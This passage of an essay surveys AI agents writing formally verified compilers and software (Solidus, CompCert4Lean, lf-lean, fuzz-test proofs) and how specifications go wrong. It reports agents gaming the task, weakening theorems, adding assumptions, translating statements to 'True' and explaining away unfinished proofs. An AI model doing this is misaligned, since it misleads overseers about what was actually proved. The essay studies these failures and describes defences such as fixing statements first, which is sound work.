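That change made the theorem stronger, but other changes could make the theorem easier to prove by making it less useful. Paradigm therefore had people decide which changes were acceptable. When agents decided, the specification tended to drift from its purpose, or the agents engaged in *reward hacking*, which means meeting a stated goal in a way that defeats its purpose.

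Paradigm also reports that no human read or wrote any of Solidus's code. If this includes the Lean definitions and theorem statements, people judged the changes only by what agents told them, which is weaker protection than reading the definitions and statements.

The finished theorem doesn't guarantee that Solidus accepts every valid Yul program, and Paradigm uses tests to check that. The theorem also leaves out *gas*, the fee for running a contract. When Paradigm announced the project, Solidus's output was almost three times as long as solc's. Paradigm warns that the compiler isn't ready for real contracts.

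### A contest to find errors in the Solidity semantics

Paradigm needs a formal semantics of Solidity before it can verify the step from Solidity to Yul. In practice, the behavior of the compiler, solc, defines the language. Agents wrote a formal semantics in Lean, called `solidity-lean`, and Paradigm invited the public to find mistakes in it.

Under the rules in Paradigm's *About the Spec Hunt Challenge*, an entrant submits a contract and a function call. The contest software compiles the contract with solc and runs it on a real EVM. It then compares the returned value, any error, the event log and the stored data with those that the Lean semantics gives. If anything differs, the entrant has found an error in the semantics.

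One credited error, which danrobinson (2026), in *d204 push-after-dangling-write deep-clears (WS2 residue)*, submitted, concerns a list whose elements each have a field called `a`:

```
arr.push();              // the list has one element
arr.push();              // it has two
S storage p = arr[1];    // p refers to the second element
arr.pop();               // remove the second element
p.a = 5;                 // write to it anyway
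arr.push();              // the list has two elements again
return arr[1].a;
```

On the EVM, the function returns 5 because the last `push` only increases the recorded length of the list and leaves the 5 in place. The Lean semantics cleared the new element first and returned 0. If somebody had built a verified compiler on this semantics, its theorem would have required the contract to return 0, whereas the same contract compiled with solc returns 5.

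The contest calls this a *soundness gap* because the semantics gives a wrong answer. In a *coverage gap*, the semantics can't run a program that solc accepts. danrobinson (2026) found one involving structures declared in a library. The semantics looked up their field types in the contract that used them instead of in the library.

After each new finding, an AI agent corrects the semantics so that nobody can score again with a disguised version of the same error. The site marks a finding as needing human review when the agent can't classify it with confidence, or when the agent's correction breaks a proof that the agent can't repair. It gave this label to an error that rappie_eth (2026) reported in *Dynamic-array copy from a fixed mapping-bearing struct element panics*.

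The top ten entrants on the contest leaderboard in Paradigm's *Break the Formal Semantics* have found 259 distinct, confirmed errors between them in 963 attempts. Lean had accepted all the faulty definitions because they were consistent and well typed. The number of errors that remain is unknown, but those already found are a strong reason not to trust an untested, AI-written semantics of a large language.

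The contest also can't reveal bugs in solc, because it treats solc as always right. An entrant who found one would earn a point for making the semantics reproduce the bug. This is reasonable if the aim is compatibility with existing contracts, but less so if the aim is a language definition that people can understand and approve.

### Translating CompCert into Lean

Axon and Solidus needed new definitions, but Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *CompCert4Lean*, started with ones that experts had used for two decades. They wanted CompCert in Lean because they expected AI agents to be better at extending it there, but Lean can't read Rocq's definitions or proofs. Many agents, working in parallel under one person's direction, translated the verified part of CompCert 3.17 for x86-64 processors in about six weeks.

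The original part has 149,038 lines of Rocq, and the translation has 391,963 lines of Lean. The team counted 4,908 proof obligations and completed them all. The human sent 1,071 messages, nearly all to organise, review or discuss the work. Only three suggested a technical solution.

For this project, the specification problem was whether the Lean definitions and theorem statements meant the same as the Rocq ones. An error in a shared definition could affect hundreds of proofs before anyone noticed. The agents therefore translated definitions and theorem statements first and left most of the proofs for later. Other agents compared the translations with the originals before large-scale proof work began.

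The first of these audits found 1,091 statements that the translation had reduced to `True`. An invented example shows the effect:

```
original:       theorem add_zero :  for every x,  x + 0 = x
translation:    theorem add_zero :  True
```

The second theorem has the right name and a valid proof, but nothing useful follows from it. Without the audit, agents could have "proved" such statements instantly, and the project would have recorded the obligations as complete.

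The whole project had appeared to build successfully because the main file didn't import any of the translated modules, so Lean compiled only that file. The agents corrected this as well, but a complete build wouldn't have exposed the vacuous statements, because a proof of `True` always passes.

Agents then repaired the definitions and audited them again, over eleven broad rounds. They had divided the project into 166 units, and at the worst point 104 had at least one critical problem. By the last broad round, one unit did. Whenever a definition changed, the units that depended on it needed a new review, even if their own text had not changed.

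One subtle problem was a definition of list membership that was logically equivalent to the original but lacked the rules later proofs needed to reason about a list one element at a time. An agent that checked only whether the two definitions were equivalent would have approved it.

Auditing and repair used about 59% of all the text the models processed, more than twice as much as the main proof stage. Wang and colleagues note that the third round found the last problem with far-reaching effects, so they could perhaps have stopped earlier, though they could not have known this at the time.

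The audit was still incomplete. In the final review of the obligations, 25 units had no accepted result. The human in charge went ahead after a limited repair and recheck, and skipped two further planned reviews. Wang and colleagues report this and don't count those reviews as passed.

### Two errors that the proofs exposed

Once the team had fixed the statements, agents worked on the proofs in small batches. Software accepted a proof only if it proved exactly the agreed statement, left existing definitions alone and used no axioms beyond Lean's three standard ones. After 4,437 obligations had been proved, the human stopped the automatic process and guided agents through the remaining 471.

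This last stage revealed two errors that the audits had missed. One was in a definition, under which converting 1.0 from single to double precision and then to a whole number gave 0 instead of 1. Several theorems about conversions were therefore false, and the agents proved them false.

The other was in a theorem about which numbers fit into a floating-point format. The format has a precision p and a limit E on its exponents. The original theorem assumes that p is positive and less than E. In the Rocq source, these assumptions apply to a whole section of the file. The Lean version declared them in a similar way, but Lean left them out of this theorem because the theorem's text didn't mention them.

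The agents found a counterexample with p = 2 and E = 1, which the original theorem excludes because 2 isn't less than 1. The number is 1, written as 1 × 2⁰:

```
the theorem's condition:     1 < 2^E       that is, 1 < 2       true
the theorem's conclusion:    0 ≤ E − p     that is, 0 ≤ −1      false
```

Lean's kernel checked the counterexample, confirming that the translated statement was wrong. The agents restored the two assumptions and proved the theorem.

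The missing assumptions made this theorem too strong. A theorem that is too strong is often false, and then the attempt to prove it fails and somebody investigates. A theorem that is too weak, like the 1,091 reduced to `True`, is easier to prove than the right one, so proving it won't reveal the error. Auditors therefore have to look especially hard for missing conclusions and extra assumptions.

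### What testing added

Wang and colleagues also compared their compiler directly with the original by compiling nearly 19,000 programs with both and examining the intermediate version of each program after each of nine successive stages. The versions were identical at every stage. To check that the test could detect errors, the team deliberately damaged several passes, and the test detected every kind of damage they tried.

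They also ran 202 functions from the specification, such as those for arithmetic, on 37.4 million inputs, and the results were again identical. For some floating-point operations, these tests are the only evidence that the Lean version agrees with CompCert, because the two define the operations differently and nobody has proved the definitions equivalent.

These tests are good evidence that the agents translated the compiler correctly, but much weaker evidence that the theorem uses the right semantics of C. Suppose the Lean semantics wrongly treated all programs with a certain kind of loop as having undefined behaviour. The compiler would still produce the same code and pass every test, but the theorem would no longer guarantee anything about those programs. Only the audits could have caught such a mistake.

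Agents can also write a C compiler without any proof. Anthropic's *Building a c compiler with a team of parallel claudes* (2026) describes a compiler of about 100,000 lines that sixteen agents wrote in Rust for about $20,000. It can build the Linux 6.9 kernel for three kinds of processor, which is far beyond anything Axon can compile. But success with one program, even a huge one, is limited evidence about others. GCC could also build Linux when Csmith's random programs exposed dozens of bugs in GCC. Solidus cost much more than Anthropic's compiler, but this doesn't show what a proof costs, because the two compilers differ in too many other ways.

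### Fixing statements before proving them

Rinard saw the same behaviour in Axon that Paraskevopoulou saw in CertiCoq. When a proof became difficult, the agent tried to settle for less. It weakened the theorem's conclusion, added assumptions, or left part of the proof unfinished and explained why this was acceptable. For the theorem that a compiler preserves behaviour, the first two changes might look like this:

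```
intended:          if compile(S) = OK(C), then C behaves as S does
weaker:            if compile(S) = OK(C), then C has some behaviour
more assumptions:  if compile(S) = OK(C) and S has no loops,
                   then C behaves as S does
```

Unfinished proofs are easy to find, because they contain the word `sorry` and Lean issues a warning. The altered theorems have complete, valid proofs, so only someone who knows what the statement should be will notice the change.

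An agent can do this without intending to deceive. If its task is to produce a proof that Lean accepts, proving an easier statement completes the task. And if the original statement is false, it has no valid proof, so either the statement or the compiler has to change. Rinard often solved such problems by adding a check elsewhere in the compiler that made the theorem true. Paraskevopoulou's decision to cover only terminating programs was also reasonable because the paper states the restriction, whereas the agent's version hid it.

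The best protection in these projects was to agree on the statements first and stop agents from changing them during proof work. Wang and colleagues sensibly let an agent reopen a statement if it had a counterexample, but not merely because it had failed to find a proof. After a statement was repaired, the affected proofs had to be checked again.

Fixing the statements first is easier for a translation, where reviewers can compare each statement with an original. For a new compiler, people may not know the right theorem at the start, as Paradigm found, but they can still require a person to approve every change and read the new statement in full. Rinard reports that later projects, which began with an agreed goal and a written plan, went more smoothly than Axon. None of the projects compared the two approaches in a controlled experiment, so the evidence for fixing statements first comes from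 a few projects whose statements went wrong in similar ways.

### Letting agents optimise under a fixed theorem

Once the theorem is fixed, people can let agents or strangers change the compiler with much less supervision. Paradigm ran a second contest, in which entrants tried to reduce the gas used by Solidus's output without changing the compiler's correctness theorem. According to Paradigm's *Beat a Formally Verified Compiler* (2026), thirteen successive records cut the total gas for a private set of test contracts by 33% in eight days, from 90.7 million to 60.8 million.

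The theorem doesn't require Solidus to accept every program, so an entry that rejected difficult contracts could still satisfy it. Paradigm relies on the private tests to prevent this, and warns that entrants may find other gaps in the verification.

Wang and colleagues gave OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra 24 hours to improve their Lean compiler, and another 24 to improve the original CompCert in Rocq. On 29 small benchmarks, programs compiled with the improved Lean compiler took 11.7% less time to run, on average, than those compiled with the original CompCert. Programs compiled with the improved Rocq version took 2.3% less. Two other models also did better in Lean on these benchmarks. But each model had only one attempt in each system, so the difference may have causes other than Lean. The Lean compiler also takes about twice as long to compile a program.

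In Lean, GPT-6 Astra added three optimisations with new proofs, including *loop unrolling*, which copies the body of a loop so that the compiler can simplify several iterations together. The model proved that copying code is safe whichever copy the program runs next. The proof holds for any choice of code to copy, so the model could try different choices without proving anything again. It tuned these choices on the benchmark programs, so other programs may speed up less, but the theorem about program behaviour still applies to them.

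## From compilers to other AI-written software

Many researchers now want to extend this approach from compilers to AI-written software, accepting a program only if it comes with a machine-checked proof. Compilers are an unusually easy case, though, because each source program determines what its compiled version must do. For most software, nobody has written down a comparable specification.

### The proposal and its supporters

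In Lorica's (2026) interview *When AI Writes the Code, Who Proves It Works?*, Lean's creator, Leonardo de Moura, explains that it doesn't matter whether a person or an AI system wrote a proof, because Lean's kernel checks every proof. People can also export a proof and run other checkers on it, two of which are now verified themselves.

*The Case Against Formal Verification, 50 Years Later* (Gavran, 2026) gives three reasons why engineers have now become interested in formal verification. People no longer understand the programs that agents write for them, so they need some other assurance. Agents also make proofs quicker to produce. And if writing code becomes very fast, the remaining gains will come from making it correct.

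Hansen (2026), in *To save software engineering from LLMs, we need a mainstream verifiable language*, cites an essay by de Moura in support and wants developers to verify whatever existing software they can and rewrite the rest. But Hansen doubts that AI provers alone will bring this about. The tools would have to work everywhere from web browsers to embedded devices, and ordinary engineers would have to know enough to ask for a proof.

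Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues set out a more ambitious version in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024). They want an AI system to come with a *world model*, which describes mathematically how the system's actions affect the world, and a *safety specification*, which defines the acceptable effects. A verifier must produce a proof that the system meets the specification according to the world model.

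ARIA, a British government research agency, funds work on this idea through its Safeguarded AI programme. According to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI programme thesis v2*, one part develops long-term foundations, and the other pays teams to apply current tools to real problems. In a 2026 call for cybersecurity projects, ARIA asks for production-grade components with machine-checked proofs of their key properties. *From Formal Methods to Fuzzing and Back* (2026) quotes the call's premise that "speed from AI does not require trust in AI". One funded project, Keystone, is building software that runs language models for many customers at once. A fault in such software could break the separation between customers whose queries share a processor.

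Others want proofs for the infrastructure that AI runs on. According to Society Speaks' *Verified Machine Learning Infrastructure* (2026), Irving and colleagues surveyed formal-methods researchers on whether formal methods could meaningfully secure that infrastructure. *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda, ranks formal verification of security properties ninth in importance. According to the agenda, proofs can't eliminate every risk but will probably secure a substantial share of the vulnerable components.

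### What a compiler has that most programs lack

The proof for a compiler and the proof for a new program have different starting points:

```
compiler:       for every source program S,  the output behaves as S does
new program:    the program satisfies Σ
```

In the first line, S supplies the specification. Someone compiling a flight controller only has to write the controller, and the compiler's theorem already covers it. In the second line, somebody has to write a different Σ for every program. If a theatre asks an agent for a booking system, there may be no existing text that determines what should happen when two customers pay for the last seat at the same moment. Mike Dodds named the general problem in the title of a 2025 Galois essay, *Specifications Don't Exist*.

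Tasks differ in how much of the specification already exists:

| Task | Source of the specification | What people still have to check |
|---|---|---|
| Translation, optimisation, refactoring | the existing program | the definition of "equivalent", once for all programs |
| Reading and writing a data format | a published standard, or a round-trip law | the formal version of the standard |
| Never crashing | one general property | which parts of the code the property covers |
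| A new feature | what its designers want | the whole specification |
| Effects on people or the physical world | what people want | the specification and a model of the world |

The same software can appear in several rows. If the theatre already has a booking system and wants an agent to translate it into another programming language, the old system is the reference. Its behaviour also determines the answer to the question about the last seat, though the theatre might prefer a different answer.

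### Translating a textbook from Rocq to Lean

The arithmetic compiler comes from *Logical Foundations*, the first volume of Software Foundations. Theorem's *lf-lean* is a translation of all 1,276 statements in that volume from Rocq to Lean, with proofs that the translations are faithful. Theorem, a formal-methods company, used AI models for nearly all the work. Each statement went through five steps:

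1. A program called rocq-dove reads the Rocq source and generates the theorem that a correct translation must satisfy.
2. An AI agent writes the Lean version.
3. An existing tool converts the Lean version back into Rocq, so that both versions are in the same logic.
4. The agent proves in Rocq that the two are equivalent.
5. A grader checks that the proof is valid, that it proves the generated theorem and that it makes no unsupported assumptions.

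People have to review the rule that generates the 1,276 theorems, but not the theorems themselves. Similarly, a compiler's developers state semantic preservation once, for all programs.

The hard part was defining "equivalent". Theorem treats two data types as equivalent if there are functions that convert each into the other and back without losing anything. This test doesn't work for theorem statements, because any two true statements would pass it. In Theorem's example, `True` would be an acceptable translation of "my C++ compiler is correct" as long as both were provable.

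Theorem's solution is to require that the two versions match part by part. If F combines C and D into a statement, the requirement is roughly this:

```
original:       F(C, D)
translation:    F′(C′, D′)
required:       the two are equivalent for every choice of C and D,
                provided that C′ matches C and D′ matches D
```

For example, in `x + 0 = x`, F is the equals sign, C is x + 0 and D is x. If C were x + 1, the original would be false, so the translation would have to be false too. A translation to `True` stays true whatever the parts are, so it fails the requirement. The specification automatically rules out the `True` statements that CompCert's translators had to find by audit.

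The models translated 1,237 statements without help. Of the other 39, six were very difficult and held up the rest. A person solved those six in about 15 hours, and the models then finished the remaining 33. Theorem estimates that without the models, the translations would have taken three person-months and the proofs two and a half person-years. The original statements have 6,000 lines, and the proofs have about 215,000.

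Over 90% of the statements depend on earlier ones, and some depend on as many as 61. No model ever succeeded in translating a statement together with more than nine of its dependencies. Theorem therefore gave the models the dependencies that had already passed and asked only for the next statement. This doesn't weaken the result, because the proofs guarantee that the pieces fit together.

A faithful translation keeps the oddities of the original, so (3 − 5) + 4 is still 4 in Lean. A company that ports an old payroll system may also want a faithful translation, at least at first, even if it keeps the old system's mistakes.

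Optimisation and refactoring work the same way, as in the Lean experiments where agents had to prove f(x) = f′(x). Theorem argues that much feature work on a large program also preserves existing behaviour, so the new specification follows easily from the old one. This is plausible for the behaviour that should stay the same. If a shop adds a second payment method, the new specification can require payments by the first method to work exactly as before, but the old program doesn't determine how the second method should work.

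### Formats and published standards

Programs that store data often have to satisfy a *round-trip law*. For a compression program, it is:

```
for every x:    decompress(compress(x)) = x
```

The law is short, easy to understand and independent of how the program works, but it's incomplete. A program that leaves its input unchanged satisfies it without compressing anything. So does a program that writes the bytes of a number in the wrong order and reads them back in the same wrong order, although no other program could open its files. As with the arithmetic compiler's subtraction, the proof succeeds because both halves share the mistake.

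A published standard can rule out the second program. RFC 1950, for example, defines the format of zlib-compressed data, including a header and a checksum. According to OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026), a Russian technology news report, researchers used Anthropic's model Claude to prove that the Linux kernel's implementation of zlib conforms to this standard. Somebody still has to turn the English text into formal definitions, but many people have implemented the standard, and a reviewer can compare the definitions with the text clause by clause.

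The company Axiom follows a similar procedure. It derives a Lean model from the production code, writes a formal reference or takes one from an independent authority, and proves that the model and the reference are equivalent. An independent reference is better, because a team that writes both the code and the reference may build the same misunderstanding into both. Axiom describes a flaw in Orchard, a payment protocol of the cryptocurrency Zcash, that went undetected through four years of testing and audit until an Anthropic model found it.

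The round-trip law also leaves out hostile input. It covers only files the compressor produced, but an attacker can send the decompressor any file. A program can satisfy the law for every x and still write past the end of an array when it opens a malformed file.

### Turning fuzz tests into proofs

The usual way to look for such faults is *fuzzing*, which means running a program on huge numbers of random or slightly altered inputs to see if any make it fail. Google's OSS-Fuzz project does this for open-source libraries. Developers write small test programs that accept arbitrary bytes and pass them to the library.

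Researchers at Anthropic and Theorem used these test programs as specifications. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes the study, which covered 123 libraries. The main change was in the range of inputs:

```
fuzzing:    for each input x that somebody tried,   test(x) exits normally
proof:      for every input x under 64 MB,          test(x) exits normally
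```

The number of possible inputs under 64 MB has more than 150 million digits, so fuzzing could never cover them all. Claude wrote the proofs in Rocq for 239 test programs. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026), exiting normally means the program doesn't crash, make a memory-safety error or fail an assertion.

This specification is easy to write because nobody has to state what the library is for. The same specification applies to an image decoder and a web page parser. In this respect it resembles a compiler's theorem, but it requires much less, since a parser that threw away its input and stopped would satisfy it.

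Assertions can make the requirement stronger. An *assertion* is a condition that the program checks while running, and a developer can use one to include the round-trip law in a fuzz test:

```
void test(bytes x) {
    bytes y = compress(x);
    assert(decompress(y) == x);
}
```

Proving that this test never fails an assertion proves the round-trip law for every x in the allowed range. How much the proofs guarantee therefore depends on what the library's developers chose to test. The proofs don't cover functions that the test programs never call.

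The proofs contain about 180 million lines of Rocq. OpenNET reports roughly 600,000 lines for a binary with 18,000 instructions, or about 33 lines per instruction. At the pace of CompCert's developers, writing all 180 million lines would have taken more than 10,000 person-years. The comparison is rough, because machine-written proofs tend to be wordier, but no group of specialists could have done the work by hand.

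Trying to prove that a program never fails is also a good way to find its bugs. Claude found hundreds of bugs that fuzzing had missed and prepared fixes for them. Some were logic errors, and others were buffer overflows, including one in the XML library libexpat that now has the vulnerability number CVE-2026-56132. Anyone can confirm these bugs by running the library on the input that breaks it, so the results don't depend on a formal model being right.

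### Proofs about the compiled binary

Claude's proofs are about compiled machine code, not the C source. This changes the trusted base. If Σ is the set of acceptable behaviours, there are two ways to show that the compiled program C stays within it:

```
through the source:    S meets Σ, and the compiler preserves S's behaviour,
                       so C meets Σ
directly:              C meets Σ
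```

A direct proof that the binary cannot crash does not depend on the semantics of the source language or on the compiler. If a miscompilation caused a crash, the proof would fail, whoever wrote the compiler. The proof also doesn't require comparing the binary with its source, as Sewell and colleagues did for seL4, because a crash can be described entirely in terms of the machine. Necula's proof-carrying code relied on the same fact.

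Keles (2026) points out in *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable* that proofs about machine code also need only one semantics, because programs in C, Rust and Go all compile to the same machine instructions. Source-level proofs need a separate semantics for each programming language. Keles expects the machine semantics to be simpler than that of a high-level language.

The drawback is that each proof covers only one binary. CompCert's theorem applies to programs not yet written, whereas a binary proof may stop being valid when a developer changes one line or switches to a newer compiler. Agents can repair the proof, but somebody has to pay for the repair with every release.

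A proof about a binary still depends on a correct machine model, which in the Anthropic and Theorem study describes a RISC-V processor and part of Linux. The proof does not protect against errors in that model like the incomplete register lists in CompCert's or the missing rule about `x18` in Axon's.

*Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* (Leip, 2026) quotes the study's own acknowledgement of another limitation. The proofs cover RISC-V programs that use musl, a small C library, while most people run the libraries in the study on x86 or ARM processors with a larger C library called glibc. For those people, the compiler is back in the trusted base. GCC might compile a program correctly for RISC-V and miscompile it for x86. The C source might also contain undefined behaviour that happens to be harmless in the RISC-V binary and dangerous in the x86 one. The bug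 fixes still help x86 users because developers make them in the source, but the proofs don't apply to their binaries.

Zellic, a security company, and its partner V12 are working on x86 programs that use glibc. Their project began in September 2026, and their first published proof covers a complete run of a small program, from the moment Linux starts it until it exits. This is harder than it sounds, since glibc does a lot of work before the program's own code begins. On x86, it typically executes about ten times as many distinct instructions at this stage as musl does on RISC-V. Leip gives the function that compares two pieces of text as an example:

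| | musl on RISC-V | glibc on the x86 processor that Zellic used |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions | 14 | 316 |
| Jumps | 4 | 45 |
| Return instructions | 1 | 12 |

Zellic's theorem has a long list of assumptions. The processor must be the same model as in the developers' test machine, nothing outside may interfere with the program, and every request to Linux for memory must succeed. The last assumption resembles the one in CompCert's semantics of `malloc` and could hide the same kind of error. The theorem also allows the program to crash during glibc's start-up, before the program's own code begins, although it limits what the program may print in that case.

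Zellic's work is thus closer to the computers people use, while Anthropic and Theorem have covered far more software. Most people run these libraries through x86 programs that load a shared copy of glibc at startup, and neither project has yet proved anything about such a program.

### New features

A program that never crashes may still behave incorrectly, and somebody has to define what counts as correct for new behaviour. Category Labs' *Finding bugs that frontier models miss* gives an example from a blockchain, a shared record of payments kept by many computers. On this blockchain, the computers agree to accept a transaction before they execute it, and the sender might spend the money for the processing fee in between. The system therefore requires each account to keep a reserve, with an exception for some users who want to empty their accounts.

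Category Labs stated the main requirement, *fee solvency*, in one sentence:

```
if the computers have accepted a transaction,
then the sender can pay at least its fee when they execute it
```

No older program contained this requirement. People had to notice that the delay created a danger, decide what would count as safe and express that in Rocq. The proof took four person-weeks in July 2025, when agents were much less useful for such work. Agents could presumably do it faster now, but they can't infer from the code alone which guarantees the designers intended.

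A system that accepted no transactions would also satisfy the property, just as a compiler that rejects every program satisfies semantic preservation. Ruling this out requires a second property specifying which transactions the system must accept, and the exception for emptying accounts complicates that second property.

Even a small component can require many such decisions. In *The proof is in the spec*, Tolmach and Klaus (2026) consider a queue that several parts of a program use at the same time. Before anyone can prove the queue correct, they have to decide whether items must come out in the order they went in, whether a request for memory can fail, and which operations other parts of the program can interrupt. A proof can be valid even if these decisions don't suit the program that uses the queue.

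### Goals about people and the physical world

Some requirements concern things that a program can't define. Suppose an agent writes software for a pump that gives a patient a drug. One could prove that the software never sets the pump above 5 millilitres an hour. Proving that the patient is safe would also require a mathematical model of how the pump responds, how the drug works and what else the patient has taken. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* calls this the world model, and the proof is only as reliable as that model.

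In the discussion of *Limitations on formal verification for AI safety*, a supporter of the approach answers that engineers should design systems so that their safety can be proved. Engineers can choose to build only programs they can verify, so they don't need an algorithm that verifies every possible program, which some people object is impossible. This is a good answer for software, but it helps less with the physical world, because engineers can't simplify the patient a pump treats. They can still prove part of what they need, such as that the pump never exceeds a dose limit, and leave the choice of limit to doctors.

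Instructions in ordinary language raise a similar problem. A customer might tell an AI agent to book a trip "without spending too much", and a checker would need a formal version of that phrase. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026), a survey of 38 studies, found that automatic translations from plain language into logic usually have correct syntax but often the wrong meaning. A plan that passes a check against a mistranslated instruction may give people false assurance.

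The survey found that runtime monitoring, which checks an agent's actions as it takes them, was the most mature approach and the only one shown to be in production use. But in one of the studies, blocking most of the individually unsafe actions did not reliably result in the task being completed safely. For example, a travel-booking agent that may not pay for a hotel above a price limit might still leave the customer with a flight but no hotel.

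### Objections from 2026

Tolmach and Klaus, who work for the verification company Runtime Verification, were responding to a post by Boris Cherny, the head of Claude Code. Cherny had asked a Claude model to formalise some of Anthropic's software in Lean, which led to sixteen sets of bug fixes. Tolmach and Klaus accept that the bugs were real and recommend the method for finding them, but they object to the conclusion that the remaining code is correct.

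Their first reason is that a model of a program may differ from the program. If an AI system reads the code and writes its own version in Lean, it can leave out an error case, and the proofs about the Lean version will still be valid. In one test, researchers asked Claude for a formal model of how the database Etcd keeps several servers in agreement. Claude essentially returned the specification from the appendix of a well-known paper on the underlying method. The model passed every check but had little to do with Etcd's code.

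The specification can also differ from what people want. Tolmach and Klaus give an example in which a model had to formalise this deliberately wrong piece of algebra:

```
if 3^x = 5,  then 3^(x+2) = 51
```

The right answer is 45, since 3^(x+2) is nine times 3^x. But the model declared x to be a natural number, and no natural number satisfies 3^x = 5. Because the premise is never true, Lean will accept a proof of the false claim. The choice of natural numbers also caused the problem with 3 − 5.

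Tolmach and Klaus describe these as engineering problems and suggest remedies. To connect a model with the code, they recommend a translator that follows fixed rules, and they cite CompCert's proof as an example of how to show that such a translator is correct. Correcting a mistake in a rule repairs every translation that used the rule, whereas a language model's translation errors have to be corrected case by case. Their company, Runtime Verification, has built such a pipeline and describes it in *From Rust Source Code to Mathematical Proof*. The pipeline uses existing tools to translate cryptographic libraries from Rust into Lean, and the company then proves that the libraries match mathematical specifications. A check that takes less work is to run the model and the program on the same generated inputs and compare the results.

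Anthropic and Theorem's proofs largely avoid the first problem because they are about the binary itself, so no language model had to describe the program. They also reduce the second, because "exits normally" is easy to understand and the tests existed before the project began. Both advantages exist only because the property is so general. A team that wanted to prove fee solvency for a binary would face both problems, because it would need to define an account balance and say where the program keeps it in memory.

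Keles is optimistic about formal verification but thinks people are too quick to trust it. Others can check a bug report by running the program and seeing it fail, but to know what it means that a program is formally verified, they have to study the definitions, the machine model and the proof checker. A proof also covers every input, so one mistake in a definition can undermine the whole proof.

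A proof should be compared with a passing test suite, because that is what somebody deciding whether to use a program usually has. Bug reports are convenient to check but don't match that person's situation. Working out what the tests don't cover is no easier than working out what a theorem doesn't cover, and may be harder, because a theorem at least has a definite statement.

Keles's argument about reputation is stronger. When researchers announced that CompCert or seL4 was verified, readers could assume that the theorem was worth proving, because specialists had spent years proving it. Other experts then reviewed the definitions and built on them. Keles guesses that AI has multiplied the amount of software by ten and the amount of "formally verified software" by a thousand, which is far more than reviewers can study. De Millo, Lipton and Perlis raised a related objection in the 1970s. They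 argued that mathematicians trust a theorem because colleagues read, use and criticise it, and that nobody would do this for proofs about programs. Proof assistants meet part of this objection by checking the proof, but they can't check whether the theorem is worth proving.

Keles therefore wants people to stop calling software "formally verified" and instead name the properties they have proved and everything they had to trust. *Accountable partial understanding* (2026) supports the same practice but takes a more favourable view of formal verification. It argues that a proof's stated boundaries are not weaknesses, because formal evidence has meaning only within them. The Anthropic and Theorem study already publishes its boundaries, which makes its result easier to use. A company that runs one of the 123 libraries can check whether a test program reaches the functions it calls, whether its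 own inputs stay under 64 MB, and whether it runs the RISC-V binary or one that no proof covers.

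## How errors in specifications are found

Suppose the specification of a sorting program requires only that the output be in ascending order:

```
(1)  for all positions i < j:   out[i] ≤ out[j]
```

The following program satisfies it for every input:

```
sort(xs) = []
```

An empty list has no two elements in the wrong order, so the proof takes one line. A program that always returns [1, 2, 3] passes as well. The specification also needs a condition that ties the output to the input:

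```
(2)  for every value v:   count(v, out) = count(v, xs)
```

Now both programs fail. If the input is [2, 1, 2], the output must contain one 1 and two 2s in ascending order, so it can only be [1, 2, 2]. For integers, the two conditions determine the output completely.

When a program sorts records, the two conditions can allow more than one output. Suppose it sorts three people by age: Ana, who is 30, Ben, who is 25, and Cem, who is also 30. Both "Ben, Ana, Cem" and "Ben, Cem, Ana" meet the conditions. Somebody who sorts a spreadsheet by name and then by age probably expects people of the same age to stay in alphabetical order. A sort that keeps tied records in their original order is *stable*, and stability needs a third condition.

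Condition (1) can also be too strict. Floating-point numbers include a value called NaN ("not a number"), which results from calculations such as 0/0. Every ≤ comparison with NaN is false, so a list that contains 1 and NaN has no ascending order, and no program can meet the specification. A developer would discover this error when the proof failed. But if the developer forgets to require stability, the proof succeeds, and the first sign of trouble may be a user's complaint.

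### Bugs in three verified distributed systems

Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, searched for bugs in IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar. These are research prototypes that keep data consistent across several servers, and each has a machine-checked proof. The researchers read the code, tested it with faulty networks and disks, and tried bugs they knew from other systems. They found sixteen bugs:

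| Where | Bugs |
|---|---|
| Specification | 2 |
| Verification tools | 3 |
| *Shim layer*, the unverified code that connects the verified part to the network and the disk | 11 |
| Verified protocols | 0 |

One specification bug was in IronFleet, whose specification did not require the servers to carry out each request exactly once. If the network delivered two copies of a client's request to add 1 to a counter, the specification would have allowed the counter to go up by 2. The other bug, in a test case for programs that use Chapar, voided the guarantee for those programs.

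Five of the eleven shim bugs came from wrong assumptions about the network or the requests that arrive over it. Verdi's server, for example, relied on a single read from a connection returning a client's whole request, so it crashed when it tried to decode a request that had only partly arrived. Chapar's algorithm requires a reliable network, but its shim used UDP, which may lose or duplicate messages. Such assumptions are part of the specification in a wider sense, because the theorem holds only if they are true.

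The researchers searched for more than eight months, looking specifically for protocol bugs, which are common even in mature unverified systems. They found none, so the proofs worked as intended. The bugs they did find were concentrated in the few hundred lines that connect verified code to everything else. MIT's *Study of correctness of verified systems*, a set of lecture notes on these results, points out that a specification may guarantee too little or too much.

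Two specification bugs in three systems are too few to calculate a rate, and experts wrote these specifications for systems they knew well. Specifications may also be incomplete by design. *Finding bugs in Raft implementations*, by Antithesis, a company that sells software testing, says that the formal specification of Raft, the protocol that Verdi implements, covers only the protocol's core.

### The audit of CLEVER

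CLEVER is a collection of 161 small programming problems for testing whether AI models can write verified code. Each entry has a description in English and a *reference specification*, which a person wrote in Lean. In *Isomorphism Is Not Enough* (2026), Sosso, Arora and Spitters concluded that 80 of the 161 specifications were arguably wrong.

Sosso and colleagues gave the English descriptions to three AI agents, based on Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Kimi K2.5. Each agent wrote its own specification and then tried to prove it equivalent to the reference. If the two were not equivalent, the agent had to state which was wrong, or that both were reasonable readings of the description, and support this with an argument or a counterexample. The researchers based their verdicts on three runs with Claude, which they inspected themselves. Of the 81 flawed entries, 80 have a faulty reference and one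 has a faulty helper function. At least one of the other two agents also found the benchmark at fault in 77 of the 81. CLEVER's developers then reviewed and accepted every finding.

These were the most common kinds of error:

| Error | References | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong meaning | 21 | a cipher that decrypts instead of encrypting |
| "And" in place of "if … then" | 15 | see below |
| Missing parentheses | 12 | a rule for calculating a length that never takes effect |
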